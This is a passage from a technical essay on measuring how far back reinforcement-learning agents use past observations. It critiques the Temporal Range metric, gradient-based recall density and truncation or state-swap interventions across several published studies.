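The argument for these formulas starts from a linear map with a single output, $y = \sum_t B_t x_t$. Three axioms determine the unnormalised score:

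- If the output depends only on the observation $k$ steps back, through a matrix $B$, the score is $\|B\|k$.
- If two maps depend on different observations, the score of their sum is the sum of their scores.
- Multiplying the map by a number $\alpha$ multiplies the score by $|\alpha|$.

Any linear map is a sum of parts that each depend on one observation, so the score has to be $\sum_t \|B_t\|(T-t)$. For the normalised score, a map that depends only on the observation $k$ steps back must score $k$, and a combination of maps must score the average of their scores, weighted by their strengths. The normalised score is therefore $\sum_t \|B_t\|(T-t)/\sum_t\|B_t\|$. For a nonlinear policy, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues replace the matrices $B_t$ with the policy's Jacobians.

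For example, if $y = 3x_{T-1} + x_{T-9}$, the unnormalised score is $3 \times 1 + 1 \times 9 = 12$ and the normalised score is $12/4 = 3$. The normalised score is an average lag, so it can be smaller than the longest lag that affects the output. Here, the output does not depend on the observation from three steps ago, and a window reaching back only three steps would leave out $x_{T-9}$.

*Between Amnesia and Chaos* (2026) instead defines the memory horizon $H$ as the lag at which the gradient drops below a threshold, set as a fraction $\varepsilon$ of its final value. For networks of damped oscillators, it derives the limit $H \le (2/g)\ln(1/\varepsilon)$, where $g$ is the weakest damping in the network. With $g = 0.1$, the limit is 92 units of time for a threshold of 1% and 138 for 0.1%. A threshold would detect the observation nine steps back in the example above, but the horizon then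 depends on the threshold, as with $I_k$.

Doubling all the outputs or rescaling all the inputs by the same factor does not change the normalised score, but changing the units of only some inputs does. Suppose an output adds the agent's position one step ago, in metres, to a sign from nine steps ago. The average lag is 5. If the position is instead given in centimetres and the network's weights compensate, the network behaves as before, but the gradient with respect to position is a hundred times smaller and the average lag becomes 8.9. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues list dependence on preprocessing and on the choice of norm among the limitations of their measure.

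### Scores of trained agents

Each agent used one of four recurrent designs: an LSTM, a GRU, LinOSS (a state-space model built from oscillators) or Long Expressive Memory (LEM), a recurrent network designed to keep gradients stable over long sequences. Each agent trained for ten million steps.

In CartPole, the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, and its observation contains almost everything it needs. Stateless CartPole hides part of the observation, and a noisy version also adds random errors. In Copy-$k$, the agent must output the observation from $k$ steps ago, so the correct lag is known. Repeat First rewards the agent for matching its first observation.

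The table gives Temporal Range in steps, with the normalised return (from 0 to 1) in brackets. The last column shows the value the published formula gives for an agent that copies perfectly at every step, with the paper's window of $T = 32$.

| Task | LEM | GRU | LSTM | LinOSS | Perfect copier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CartPole | 9.9 (0.99) | 1.9 (1.00) | 9.6 (0.96) | 12.4 (0.91) | |
| Stateless CartPole | 12.5 (0.89) | 4.4 (1.00) | 13.7 (0.93) | 12.5 (0.80) | |
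| Noisy Stateless CartPole | 12.3 (0.53) | 9.8 (0.49) | 15.3 (0.41) | 14.2 (0.47) | |
| Repeat First | 17.8 (0.54) | 3.7 (0.36) | 12.5 (1.00) | 21.2 (0.91) | |
| Copy-1 | 10.6 (0.98) | 8.4 (0.98) | 12.3 (0.44) | 11.1 (0.85) | 7.7 |
| Copy-3 | 12.1 (0.82) | 7.9 (0.95) | 17.3 (0.39) | 13.3 (0.46) | 11.5 |
| Copy-5 | 15.1 (0.46) | 10.5 (0.65) | 17.3 (0.33) | 14.7 (0.39) | 13.9 |
| Copy-10 | 16.6 (0.52) | 12.2 (0.47) | 15.9 (0.41) | 16.7 (0.51) | 18.4 |

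As expected, every design scores higher on Copy-10 than on Copy-1, and hiding part of the CartPole observation raises every score, although the LinOSS score rises only from 12.4 to 12.5. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also compared the scores with truncation tests and regard the two as broadly in agreement.

The size of the scores is harder to explain. All four designs performed well on CartPole, but the GRU's score was 1.9 and the others' were between 9.6 and 12.4. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues conclude that LEM and the LSTM "genuinely rely on longer history" on CartPole. Yet Copy-1 requires an agent to look back only one step, and its scores range from 8.4 to 12.3. Poor learning cannot be the main reason for these high scores, because the LEM and GRU agents solved Copy-1 almost perfectly.

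### Why copying from one step back does not score 1

The formula itself produces most of this. Consider an agent that copies perfectly, so that $y_s = x_{s-k}$ at every step. The observation at step $t$ affects only one output, at step $t+k$. Its weight is therefore $1/(T-t)$, provided that step $t+k$ is still inside the window. Multiplying this weight by the lag $T-t$ gives 1. There are $T-k$ such observations, so the numerator is $T-k$. The denominator is $\frac{1}{k} + \frac{1}{k+1} + \dots + \frac{1}{T-1}$, and the score is

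$$\hat\rho_T = \frac{T-k}{H_{T-1} - H_{k-1}}, \qquad H_n = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1n,$$

with $H_0 = 0$. For $T = 32$ this gives the last column of the table.

The formula averages over outputs at every step but measures every lag from the end of the window. With $k = 1$, the first observation affects only the output at step 2, but the formula counts this as a lag of 31 instead of 1.

Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues' proof that a copier scores exactly $k$ assumes that the agent outputs zeros at every step before the last. The proof is correct for that case, because only the observation at step $T-k$ has any weight and it is $k$ steps from the end of the window. Their axioms also concern a single output, so they do not justify averaging over the outputs of a whole window.

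A variant of the measure offers a check on this explanation. The appendix of the paper repeats the measurements with the largest influence on any later output in place of the average. Every observation that a perfect copier uses then has the same weight, and the score is the midpoint of the lags from $k$ to $T-1$:

$$\hat\rho_T^{\max} = \frac{k+T-1}{2}.$$

For $k = 1$ the formula gives 16, and LEM scored 16.0. For $k = 3$, 5 and 10 it gives 17, 18 and 20.5, while LEM scored 15.9, 16.7 and 17.9, but LEM was also further from copying perfectly on these tasks. An agent whose strongest past influence is always the previous observation should score 16 on any task. On CartPole, the four designs scored between 16.0 and 16.4. Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues attribute the clustering of scores in this version to similar peak gradients across tasks, but the window length determines where the scores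 cluster.

The averaged version also makes the scores of different agents more similar. Suppose that an observation's influence falls by the same factor at every step. Factors of 0.5 and 0.9 mean that the influence of past observations has average lags of 2 and 10 steps, but the Temporal Ranges are 9.0 and 12.9. Under the same assumption, the CartPole scores of LEM and the LSTM would correspond to average lags of about 3 steps, and the score of LinOSS to about 8. These conversions are rough because they assume exponential decay, but they suggest much less reliance on old observations than the published scores do.

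The calculation doesn't explain the GRU's low scores. If an observation's influence depended only on its age, no agent could score below 7.7 with a 32-step window, but the GRU did on three tasks. The most influential observations might have been concentrated near the end of the window. However, the GRU scored 16.1 on CartPole in the version that uses the maximum, which suggests that observations throughout the window had similar peak influence. If the peaks were all equal, the averaged score could not fall below about 6. The published figures do not show how the GRU's score of 1.9 arose, so that score is weak evidence that the GRU looks back less than the other designs.

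A small difference between the score and $k$ is not a sign of accuracy either. For the GRU, the mean absolute difference falls from 7.4 on Copy-1 to 2.3 on Copy-10, while for a perfect copier it would rise from 6.7 to 8.4. The GRU's score on Copy-10 is therefore closer to $k$ than a perfect copier's would be, even though its return is only 0.47.

### Measuring lag from each output

The remedy is to compute an average lag for each output separately, counting back from that output, and only then average over outputs:

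$$\bar\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_s \frac{\sum_{t \le s}\|J_{s,t}\|\,(s-t)}{\sum_{t \le s}\|J_{s,t}\|},$$

where the outer sum covers the $N$ outputs that depend on at least one observation. For a perfect copier, each fraction is $k$, and so is the average, for any window longer than $k$.

This is close to the measure in *On Measuring Long-Range Interactions in Graph Neural Networks* (Bamberger, Gutteridge and colleagues, 2025), which is the source of Temporal Range's axioms. The paper studies how far apart two nodes in a network of connections can be and still affect each other. It computes the range for each output node as the average distance to the nodes that influence it, then averages over nodes. Its locality axiom requires the range at a node to depend only on the influences that node receives. If time steps are treated as nodes on a line, locality rules out measuring every lag from the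 end of the window.

The corrected formula also includes the present observation, at lag 0, which Temporal Range leaves out. This matters for tasks like CartPole. Suppose 99.9% of the influence on an agent's action comes from the present observation and 0.1% from the one before. Temporal Range counts only the 0.1% and gives this agent 7.7, the same as a perfect copier on Copy-1, while the corrected average is 0.001.

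Averaging the fractions weights every output equally, while dividing the sum of the numerators by the sum of the denominators makes outputs with large gradients dominate the result. As with $I_k$, neither average will reveal a single important decision among many routine ones, so looking at the separate values for each output also helps.

For agents that can't be differentiated, Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues also suggest training a small LEM network on the same task and measuring that network instead. This substitute can show how one network solves the task, but their own results are a reason not to use it to describe the original agent. The four designs often scored very differently on the same task, with scores ranging from 3.7 to 21.2 on Repeat First.

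### A network that remembers with almost no gradient

Correcting the lags does not help if the gradient itself misses the memory. A network with a single number as its state is enough to show this:

$$h_t = \tanh(2h_{t-1} + x_t), \qquad h_0 = 0.$$

If the first input is +1 and all later inputs are 0, the state goes to 0.76, 0.91, 0.95 and 0.96, and remains near 0.96. If the first input is −1, the state ends up near −0.96. An agent that turns up when the state is positive and down when it is negative will turn according to the first input after any delay. Replacing that input always reverses the turn, so $I_k = 1$ at every lag.

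The gradient looks entirely different. The derivative of each state with respect to the one before is

$$\frac{\partial h_t}{\partial h_{t-1}} = 2(1 - h_t^2),$$

which is about 0.17 when the state is near 0.96 or −0.96. Each further step therefore multiplies the gradient by 0.17:

| Lag | Change in the state if +1 becomes −1 | Derivative with respect to the first input |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.82 | 0.15 |
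| 3 | 1.91 | 0.005 |
| 10 | 1.92 | 0.00000002 |
| 100 | 1.92 | about $10^{-78}$ |

By lag 60, the derivative is too small for the 32-bit numbers that neural networks commonly use, so a computer rounds it to 0. The corrected average lag doesn't help here either. Long after the cue, it is about 0.2 steps, because the gradient mostly reflects the latest inputs, whose small effects never change the turn.

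Networks of this kind are called latches, after the electronic circuits that store one bit. Later inputs smaller than 0.53 in size cannot reverse the sign of a latch's state, however long they last. A single input of −1 cannot reverse a settled positive state either, but three in a row can. After any disturbance that does not reverse its sign, the state returns to 0.96 or −0.96. This pull makes the latch reliable because it removes the effects of noise, but it also removes the effects of small changes in the first input, so the gradient vanishes.

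*Learning Long-Term Dependencies with Gradient Descent is Difficult* (Bengio, Simard and Frasconi, 1994) proved a general version of this for networks that store information with attractors, which are states or sets of states that nearby states move towards. A network is robustly latched if its state stays in a region where repeated updates shrink small differences. The derivative of the present state with respect to an old one then tends to zero as the lag grows. *Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks for Long-Term Dependencies* (El Hihi and Bengio) later proposed units that update less often, so that the product has fewer factors. At lag 100, a unit that updates every ten steps contributes ten factors instead of a hundred.

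Bengio and colleagues used the result to explain a difficulty in training. They trained a single tanh neuron, like the one above, by adjusting its first three inputs and its recurrent weight, with random noise as the later inputs. In sequences of 20 steps, training seldom succeeded if the noise was strong or the initial weight was small, and it succeeded even less often in longer sequences. The theorem also implies that when we measure memory in a trained network, we should expect a robust memory of this type to have a vanishing gradient.

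The running sum avoids the vanishing gradient but doesn't protect the stored value from noise. If the sum starts at +1 and 0.2 or −0.2 is added at random for 100 steps, it ends up negative 31% of the time, while the latch never changes sign under the same noise. An LSTM cell can avoid both problems if its forget gate stays at 1 and its input gate stays closed, because the gradient through the cell is then 1 and the noise cannot enter. The theorem does not cover this cell because the cell has no attractor pulling its state back. A trained LSTM may work like a latch or like this ideal cell, depending on its weights.

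This could be relevant to the Repeat First results. An agent that depended only on the first observation should have a Temporal Range of 31, if the window starts with the episode. The LSTM had a perfect return but a Temporal Range of 12.5. It might have held the first observation in a latch with very small gradients, or it might have copied its own recent actions, if it received them as input, and the score alone isn't enough to determine which.

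Gradients can also be far too large. If the first input of the latch is exactly 0, the state stays at 0, and each step doubles the derivative. At lag 20 the derivative is over a million, although the state always stays between −1 and 1. Pascanu and colleagues attribute such explosions to the boundary between two attractors. A tiny change that pushes the state across this boundary eventually sends it to a different attractor.

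Running the network twice, once with a first input of +1 and once with −1, avoids both errors and gives the correct change at any lag. Averaging the derivative over many first inputs between −1 and +1 also works in principle, because the integral of the derivative equals the full change of 1.92. But at lag 20 nearly all of that integral comes from an interval a few millionths wide around 0. A hundred randomly chosen values would almost certainly miss that interval, and an evenly spaced grid that included 0 would give an average in the thousands.

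## Influence the task does not call for

Even an accurate influence profile does not show whether the task calls for the influence. An agent may respond to a frame from 50 steps ago because it needs that frame, or because training never taught it to ignore the frame. To distinguish these cases, one can train the same kind of agent on two versions of a game, one that shows everything relevant at every step and one that hides part of it. In the first version, the best action and its value depend only on the current frame, so any influence from earlier frames is unnecessary.

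### Games in pairs

Wang, He and colleagues (2025) built a set of such pairs in *POPGym Arcade*, with ten games at three levels of difficulty each. Both versions of a game have the same rules, five actions and picture format, so the researchers could keep the networks and training settings identical. A later version of the paper appeared at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026 as *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade*.

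In Navigator, the agent has to reach a treasure without touching explosives. The full version always shows the treasure and explosives, while the other shows them only at the first step. In CartPole, the cart and pole disappear after the first step, leaving two arrows that show their velocities, so the agent has to add up velocities to work out the pole's angle. In Skittles, the agent dodges falling blocks, and each block has a 50% chance of appearing in any given frame. A block passes through 11 rows, so it appears at least once with probability $1 - 0.5^{11}$, or 0.9995.

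Wang and colleagues trained seven memory models with five random seeds each. Four were a GRU, a simplified version called MinGRU, a transformer and a linear-attention transformer. The others were the Linear Recurrent Unit (LRU), a state-space model whose memory fades at rates that do not depend on the input; the Gated Delta Network (GDN), which uses the delta rule; and a test-time training (TTT) layer, whose state is a small set of weights that training continues to update during the episode. A network without memory served as the baseline. The networks learned to estimate each action's Q value, the expected return after taking it. A direct connection let every network bypass its memory, so the design did not force it to use the past.

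### Equal returns, different agents

Let $R_{\text{full}}(f)$ and $R_{\text{part}}(f)$ be the average returns of memory model $f$ on the fully and partially observed games. The observability gap is how much the model loses when part of the game is hidden, and the memory bias is how much better it plays the full games than the network without memory:

$$G(f) = R_{\text{full}}(f) - R_{\text{part}}(f), \qquad B(f) = R_{\text{full}}(f) - R_{\text{full}}(\text{no memory}).$$

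It follows that

$$R_{\text{part}}(f) = R_{\text{full}}(\text{no memory}) + B(f) - G(f).$$

On the partially observed games, GDN had a return of 0.469 and MinGRU 0.471, which looks like a tie. But GDN's gap was 0.090 smaller and its bias 0.091 lower. GDN coped better with missing information, but it played worse when nothing was missing, and the two differences almost cancel. Averaging the published returns for each game gives these figures for the baseline and five of the memory models:

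| Network | Return, partially observed | Observability gap | Memory bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRU | 0.59 | 0.07 | −0.01 |
| MinGRU | 0.47 | 0.14 | −0.06 |
| GDN | 0.47 | 0.05 | −0.15 |
| No memory | 0.44 | 0.23 | 0 |
| TTT | 0.41 | 0.01 | −0.26 |
| Transformer | 0.40 | 0.11 | −0.16 |

Wang and colleagues interpret the negative biases as a penalty for having memory. The LRU's bias is negative only because of Tetris, and would be about +0.02 without that game. In the full version of Tetris, every memory model scored about −0.99, while the baseline averaged −0.34.

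A small gap can also result from poor play in both versions, which is why TTT has the smallest gap in the table. The clearest example is Autoencode, a game of naming cards in reverse order. Five human players averaged 0.79 at the easiest level when the cards stayed on the screen and 0.28 when they did not. The LRU agents scored 0.26 and 0.27, a gap of about zero, because they never learned to use the cards on the screen.

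The gap can even be negative. At the hardest level of Battleship, the LRU agents scored 0.60 with most of the board's markers hidden and 0.47 with all visible. Extra information cannot hurt an ideal player, so training must have gone worse when all the markers were visible. Both measures therefore depend on both memory and how well training went. Wang and colleagues suggest using the measures to adjust a network's size. A larger state tended to reduce the gap, but too many recurrent layers made the bias worse.

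### Recall density and value smearing

Returns do not show which frames an agent responds to. For that, Wang and colleagues used gradients. For an episode cut off at step $n$, they add up the sensitivity of all the Q values at that step to each earlier observation $o_t$, then divide by the total:

$$z_t = \sum_a \left\|\frac{\partial Q_n(a)}{\partial o_t}\right\|_1, \qquad \delta_t = \frac{z_t}{\sum_{i=0}^{n} z_i}.$$

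The norm here is the sum of the absolute values over all pixels. To combine episodes of different lengths, they replace $t$ by the fraction $\tau = t/n$ and average over episodes, which gives the recall density. Because it is measured back from a single decision, it avoids the problem with lags in Temporal Range.

Wang and colleagues found that frames from the first two-thirds of an episode had a significant effect on the final Q values in all the fully observed games. An agent that used only the present picture would have all its recall density at $\tau = 1$. After 90 steps, those early frames are at least 30 steps old, and some showed an empty board. They call this effect value smearing and found it with every memory model. The LRU and GRU agents they examined most closely had stable returns by the end of training, so unfinished training is unlikely to explain the effect.

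As with the delivery robot's points, an old frame that shifts all the Q values equally adds to the recall density without changing the action. But Wang and colleagues repeated the analysis with PPO, an algorithm that trains the policy directly, and found that the action probabilities also depended on old frames.

Summing over pixels can also give most of the recall density to a picture that never changes a decision. A picture of 128 by 128 pixels in three colours contains 49,152 numbers. Suppose the Q value has a gradient of 1 with respect to one number in the present picture, and 0.001 with respect to every number in one old picture. The old picture then gets 98% of the recall density, even if it is the same in every episode, as an opening screen might be, and so never affects what the agent does. This can happen because a gradient includes sensitivity to pictures that never occur in the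 game.

### Whether the surplus is always a mistake

A value estimate that depends on the past can be correct even in a fully observed game. *Generalised Bellman recurrence and three dualities in sequential decision-making* (2026) proves, under certain conditions on the task, that two histories with the same summary have the same value for every policy that acts on that summary alone. An agent with memory may not act on the summary alone. If a strange frame will cause it to make a bad move ten steps later, its expected return drops as soon as the frame appears, and a good estimate should drop too. Some of the smearing could therefore be an accurate prediction of the agent's mistakes.

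Wang and colleagues ran one relevant experiment, though for a different reason. They set the discount factor to 0 for an LRU agent in CartPole, so it learned to predict only the immediate reward, which later mistakes cannot affect. Its estimate still depended on old frames. But CartPole is a weak test, because the standard game gives the same reward at every step until the pole falls. The correct estimate therefore hardly varies, and the gradients may have been too small to matter.

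Memory may also be useful in some of the full versions. NoisyPole adds random noise to the positions and speeds in CartPole. In the full version at the hardest level, the LRU agents scored 0.97 and the network without memory scored 0.70. The extra layers might explain the difference, but if the LRU agents were averaging out noise over several frames, the influence of earlier frames was useful.

### Corrupting an old frame

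The gradient results alone would not be very alarming, since a single bad frame might do little harm if influence is spread thinly over many frames. To test this, Wang and colleagues recorded games by trained agents, added noise to one earlier frame, and ran the network again on the altered recording. They compared the Q values after subtracting their average over the five actions, which removes any shift that all actions share.

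The single noisy frame changed which action the agent preferred. With an LRU agent in CartPole, it could still do so 50 and 100 steps later. A small effect is enough when two actions have similar Q values. If the values are 0.52 and 0.50, an old frame that lowers the first by 0.03 relative to the second reverses the choice.

Noise is an imperfect test because the layers that process images were not trained on such pictures and might respond erratically to them. So Wang and colleagues also shuffled the first few observations of a recording, which keeps the pictures ordinary and changes only their order. Shuffling changed later Q values too, for LRU agents in Battleship and Minesweeper and for a transformer agent in CartPole, so the effect had to come through memory.

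Such tests show surplus influence only if the current frame contains everything the agent needs. In the partially observed CartPole, only the first frame shows the pole, so an agent with a good memory should react if someone corrupts that frame. For this reason, Wang and colleagues emphasise the fully observed games, though they report similar results for the partially observed ones.

Changing an old input changes later choices, so the influence is real, but it is poor evidence of useful memory. An agent may choose differently when a frame from 100 steps ago is replaced with noise, yet be unable to report or use anything the frame showed. Surplus influence also does not show that useful memory is absent. The project page for *Investigating Memory in RL with POPGym Arcade* describes the agents as "memorizing noise rather than extracting state", which goes too far. The LRU agents were sensitive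 to irrelevant frames, but they lost only 0.07 of return when information was hidden, so they must have extracted much of the state.

### Where the surplus may come from

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiment with paired games. *Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (Wang, He and Jin, 2026), a follow-up by two of the same lead authors, suggests a cause. It froze agents' recurrent units at random weights and trained only the layers around them. In one task, the agent sees a single bit, then a run of zeros, and finally has to repeat the bit. Agents with a frozen LRU always succeeded at delays of up to 256 steps, compared with 512 for a trained LRU. On four partially observed games from POPGym Arcade, the frozen version scored 0.694 and the trained one 0.624.

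A recurrent unit can carry traces of old inputs for hundreds of steps before it has learned anything. The later layers must learn which traces to ignore, and in a fully observed game, training may do little to teach them this. During training, the old frames always come from the agent's own ordinary play, so a slight response to them may not hurt the agent's play until an unusual frame arrives. Wang, He and Jin did not measure recall density or corrupt any frames, so this explanation of smearing is still a guess.

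Results from other kinds of agent fit the idea that networks adapt to the histories they are trained on. *Quantifying Memory Use in Reinforcement Learning with Temporal Range* reports that agents do worse in ordinary CartPole when they receive only the present observation, even though it contains nearly everything they need. The paper says this is probably because they were trained with full histories.

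*Understanding and Improving Length Generalization in Recurrent Models* reports a related problem in language models. Buitrago Ruiz and Gu compared a model's next-token probabilities with and without the beginning of a text. Removing the beginning made a large difference for a Mamba-2 model with 1.3 billion parameters, even though the texts were four times as long as those in training and one would expect almost no difference. They attribute this to the model having trained only on states that arise soon after an empty start. Training it for another 500 steps, about 0.1% of the original training budget, with each text starting from the state left by a different text, corrected the problem.

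Robots that learn by imitating experts can also pick up misleading patterns from the past. An expert's next movement usually resembles the last one, so a network can predict it well by copying the previous action and making little use of the camera images. But *Learning Long-Context Diffusion Policies via Past-Token Prediction* (2025) found that modern diffusion policies, which generate actions by gradually removing noise, depended less on past actions than the experts did. A long input history therefore does not always give the past more influence than the task calls for.

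### Consequences for an audit

A long measured horizon does not prove that an agent needs or can use old information. If a fully observed version of the task exists, its recall density provides a baseline. Suppose frames from the first two-thirds of an episode receive 40% of the density in the fully observed version and 45% in the partially observed one. Most of that 45% may then have nothing to do with the missing information. Subtracting one figure from the other would not reliably isolate the effect of the missing information, however, because the two agents were trained separately and each density is a share of a total that can differ between them.

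Influence beyond what the task requires also matters to an auditor. An agent that behaves well in tests that always start from a clean state may act differently after an odd input 100 steps earlier, and those tests would miss this. A better test is to hold the present situation fixed, vary the irrelevant history before it, and record how often the action changes and how much return is lost. The varied histories should contain only inputs the agent could actually meet.

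Wang and colleagues studied only agents that learned pixel games from scratch without a model of the world, and tested no language models. They also say they have not proved that smearing causes the lower returns. An auditor could still apply the same design to a language-model agent that repairs software. The auditor would give the agent the same code, error message and instructions after two different, irrelevant jobs, and check whether it makes the same repair. Such agents often choose their words at random, so the auditor would need repeated runs with each history to separate the effect of the earlier job from ordinary variation.

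## Removing or replacing the past

A direct way to test whether an agent depends on an old observation is to remove or replace the observation and see what the agent does. Unlike a gradient, this test detects the latch network's memory. But an agent can fail the test either because it lacks information it needs or because its network received a kind of input that never occurred in training.

### Five interventions

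Researchers use five main interventions:

- In a truncation test, one resets the hidden state to its starting value before every decision, feeds in only the last $m$ observations, and lets the agent act on the result. Repeating this for several values of $m$ shows how much recent history the agent needs to perform as it normally does.
- To replace one observation, one changes it in a recorded episode and runs the network on the altered recording. This is how one measures $I_k$, the influence of a single observation at lag $k$.
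- To freeze the state, one stops updating it at a chosen moment. This shows whether the agent needs anything that its state would have taken in later. It makes sense only if new observations can also reach the decision by another route, such as attention to recent frames.
- In a state swap, one replaces the state with one from another episode. This shows whether the agent needs the contents specific to its own episode, and whether it will act on someone else's.
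- To retrain with limited history, one trains a new agent that never receives more than $m$ observations. The result is about the task, because it shows how well an agent can do with that much history. It does not show what the original agent uses.

The result also depends on whether the test runs on a recording or live. In Repeat First, an agent whose input includes its previous action can succeed by copying that action. Replacing the first observation in a recording leaves the original actions in the later inputs, so the agent keeps copying them and its later choices do not change. In a live run, the replacement changes the agent's first action, and the agent repeats the new action until the end. The recording isolates the effect that passes through the network's state, while the live run also includes effects that pass through the agent's actions and surroundings.

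### Blind agents in unfamiliar houses

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents*, Wijmans, Savva and colleagues (2023) trained agents to walk to a given point in simulated copies of real houses. At each step the agent receives the goal's coordinates, its own position and its heading, but nothing about the walls. It can turn 10 degrees or move forward 25 centimetres, and it has 2,000 steps to stop within 20 centimetres of the goal. With the full memory of their LSTM networks, the agents succeeded in 95.1% of episodes in houses they had not trained in.

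When the researchers rebuilt the memory from a single observation, success fell almost to zero. One likely reason is that an agent needs at least two position readings to notice that a step forward did not move it as usual, which is the only way it can recognise a collision. Performance rose as the agents remembered more steps, up to about 1,000, in which they walked 89 metres on average.

This does not mean that a typical decision depends on information from 1,000 steps earlier. The most distant goals were 30 metres away, and the agents' routes were about 1.6 times as long as the shortest ones. At 89 metres per 1,000 steps, even these journeys should take only about 500 steps, so a 1,000-step window would remove nothing from them. The last part of the rise must therefore come from unusually long episodes. Performance in a truncation test always levels off once the window is longer than the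 episodes, however far back the agent could have used information. Plotting the results separately for short and long episodes would help to show whether a plateau reflects the length of the episodes or how far back the agent uses information.

Wijmans and colleagues point out that truncation puts the agent outside its training conditions. They describe the truncated agent as still on a valid journey, but one with a different starting point, where it might not have taken the same actions. The mismatch may be larger than they describe, because their formula feeds in the original position readings, which are relative to the true start, whereas the first reading in a training episode was always zero.

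The researchers therefore also trained agents with a fixed window. These agents did better than truncated agents with equally long windows, but even with 256 steps they fell short of the agents with unlimited memory. The researchers could not go beyond 256, because training with a window of 128 already took 128 times as much computation as usual. Performance did not rise steadily with the window, and they suspect this is because the training method in effect enlarges the batches of data. If an agent with 256 steps had matched the others, that would have proved 256 steps to be enough, but its shortfall could mean either that the task demands more history or only that training went less well.

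In a further experiment, they trained a second agent to start with the first agent's final memory and make the same journey. The second agent scored 85.0% for path efficiency, compared with 62.9% for the first. (The score is the shortest path's length divided by the actual path's length, with failures counted as zero.) Second agents that started with an empty memory scored 13 points lower than those given a real one, so the memory accounts for only 13 of the 22 points gained. The memory therefore contained useful information about the house, but this experiment, like decoding, doesn't show that the first agent used it, because the second agent learned its own way of reading the memory.

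### A robot's memory cleared, frozen and swapped

Park and colleagues applied most of these interventions to MemJev, their robot memory system, which attends to the last eight frames and uses a recurrent state for anything older. A vision-language model chooses the next subgoal, such as which cup to lift, and a separate policy without memory carries it out. The table gives the percentage of successful episodes. In the Counting tasks, the robot has to repeat something a set number of times, and the Permanence tasks involve hidden objects. In the Reference tasks, the robot has to identify an object or place from earlier events, and in the Imitation tasks it repeats a movement it has watched.

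| Condition | All tasks | Counting | Permanence | Reference | Imitation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 57.3 | 67.0 | 49.5 | 65.3 | 47.5 |
| State rebuilt from the last eight frames | 26.8 | 16.0 | 39.0 | 26.0 | 26.0 |
| State frozen once the robot starts to act | 39.5 | 13.0 | 42.0 | 57.0 | 46.0 |
| State swapped with another episode's | 36.6 | 42.0 | 45.0 | 28.0 | 31.5 |
| Video demonstration kept out of the state | 33.9 | 68.5 | 21.5 | 35.0 | 10.5 |
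| Retrained without recurrent memory | 38.2 | 41.5 | 38.5 | 38.0 | 35.0 |

Each intervention used the same weights and the same 800 test episodes. The intervention rows come from single runs, but the differences are too large to be chance. With the rebuilt state, for example, only the intact model succeeded in 259 episodes, and only the altered model succeeded in 18.

Freezing the state and leaving out the demonstration have opposite effects on Counting and Imitation, which shows when the useful information arrived in each. Freezing the state ruins performance on Counting, where the robot has to count its own repetitions while it acts, but lowers Imitation by only 1.5 points. Leaving out the demonstration reduces Imitation to 10.5% and doesn't harm Counting, whose tasks have no demonstration.

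Removing everything older than eight frames leaves Permanence at 39.0%, but removing only the demonstration lowers it to 21.5%. The system's design may explain this apparent paradox. When the robot makes its first choices, the last eight frames still include the end of the video. MemJev then keeps the chosen location, outside the recurrent state, until it selects a different subgoal. The paper's "no memory" condition therefore leaves one small memory in place. Anyone running such a test has to find every place where old information can survive.

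For the nine tasks in which a video shows the evidence before the robot acts, Park and colleagues also compared the robot's decisions by how long ago the video had ended. Eight frames cover 6.4 seconds. Between 51 and 65 seconds after the video (about 64 to 81 frames), the intact model chose the correct subgoal in 70.6% of decisions, compared with 50.6% with the state frozen and 30.6% with the state rebuilt. The frozen model had only its latest frames and what its state contained when the video ended, so its 20-point advantage over the rebuilt state suggests that information from the video still helped about a minute later. These late decisions come only from episodes that were still running, so the mix of tasks may differ from that at earlier times.

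### Lost information or unfamiliar input

With only eight frames each, the model with the rebuilt state succeeded in 26.8% of episodes and the retrained model in 38.2%. This gap indicates that truncation did more than remove information. It also forced the intact model to work with a short memory, which it had never had to do, whereas retraining gave a network the chance to learn how. Of the 30.5 points lost under truncation, roughly 19 are due to information missing from the eight frames and 11 to the intact model being unprepared for that loss. The split is approximate, partly because it rests on one retrained model.

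The gap between the two models is 25.5 points in Counting, 12 in Reference, 9 in Imitation and zero in Permanence. A state built from eight frames probably resembles one from near the start of an episode, when the robot has not yet completed any repetitions. The model would then carry on as if the count were zero rather than unknown. A frozen state should produce the same false zero, and success in Counting is similarly low with one, at 13.0%. A swapped state comes from the corresponding point in another episode, so it usually contains a plausible count, and success is 42.0%, almost the same as for the retrained model. Park and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits all four figures.

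The same effect appears in a different kind of agent. Wang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Remember Less, Adapt Longer*, built a transformer that attends to at most 32 recent steps and summarizes everything older in four vectors, which it rewrites every 32 steps. In one of their tasks, CountRecall, the agent sees a stream of 104 cards and has to say how many cards of a given category have appeared so far. It was right 98.9% of the time, compared with 68.0% for an agent trained without a summary. When the researchers cleared the first agent's summary at every rewrite, it did much worse than the agent trained without one. In a T-maze, the agent with its summary cleared did no better than one that always turns the same way.

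They also blocked the summary without erasing it, by subtracting a number $\beta$ from the attention scores of its four vectors. Attention weights are proportional to the exponentials of these scores, so if the summary normally receives a share $s$ of the attention, its new share is

$$s' = \frac{s\,e^{-\beta}}{s\,e^{-\beta} + 1 - s}.$$

A share of 30% falls to 5.5% at $\beta = 2$ and approaches zero as $\beta$ grows. The agent's losses increased with $\beta$. With the summary completely blocked, it again did worse on CountRecall than the agent trained without one. So blocking access to stored information, even when that information is intact, can make an agent perform worse than if it had never learned to rely on it.

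An older experiment shows how this complicates comparisons between agents. *Recurrent Experience Replay in Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Kapturowski, Ostrovski and colleagues, 2019) describes R2D2, an agent that learned from stored stretches of past play. The researchers trained some agents with the hidden state set to zero at the start of each stretch, and others with the state saved during play. They then gradually cut the history available to the trained agents, from the full length to none. The agents trained with saved states lost performance faster, which may mean that they had learned to use more of the past. But a truncation test also starts with the hidden state at zero, as the other agents had done throughout training, so those agents may have been better prepared for the test.

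One way around the problem is to start from real states. Take two states, $s$ and $s'$, from the same point in two other episodes, run the network from each of them on the same last $m$ observations, and compare the resulting action probabilities:

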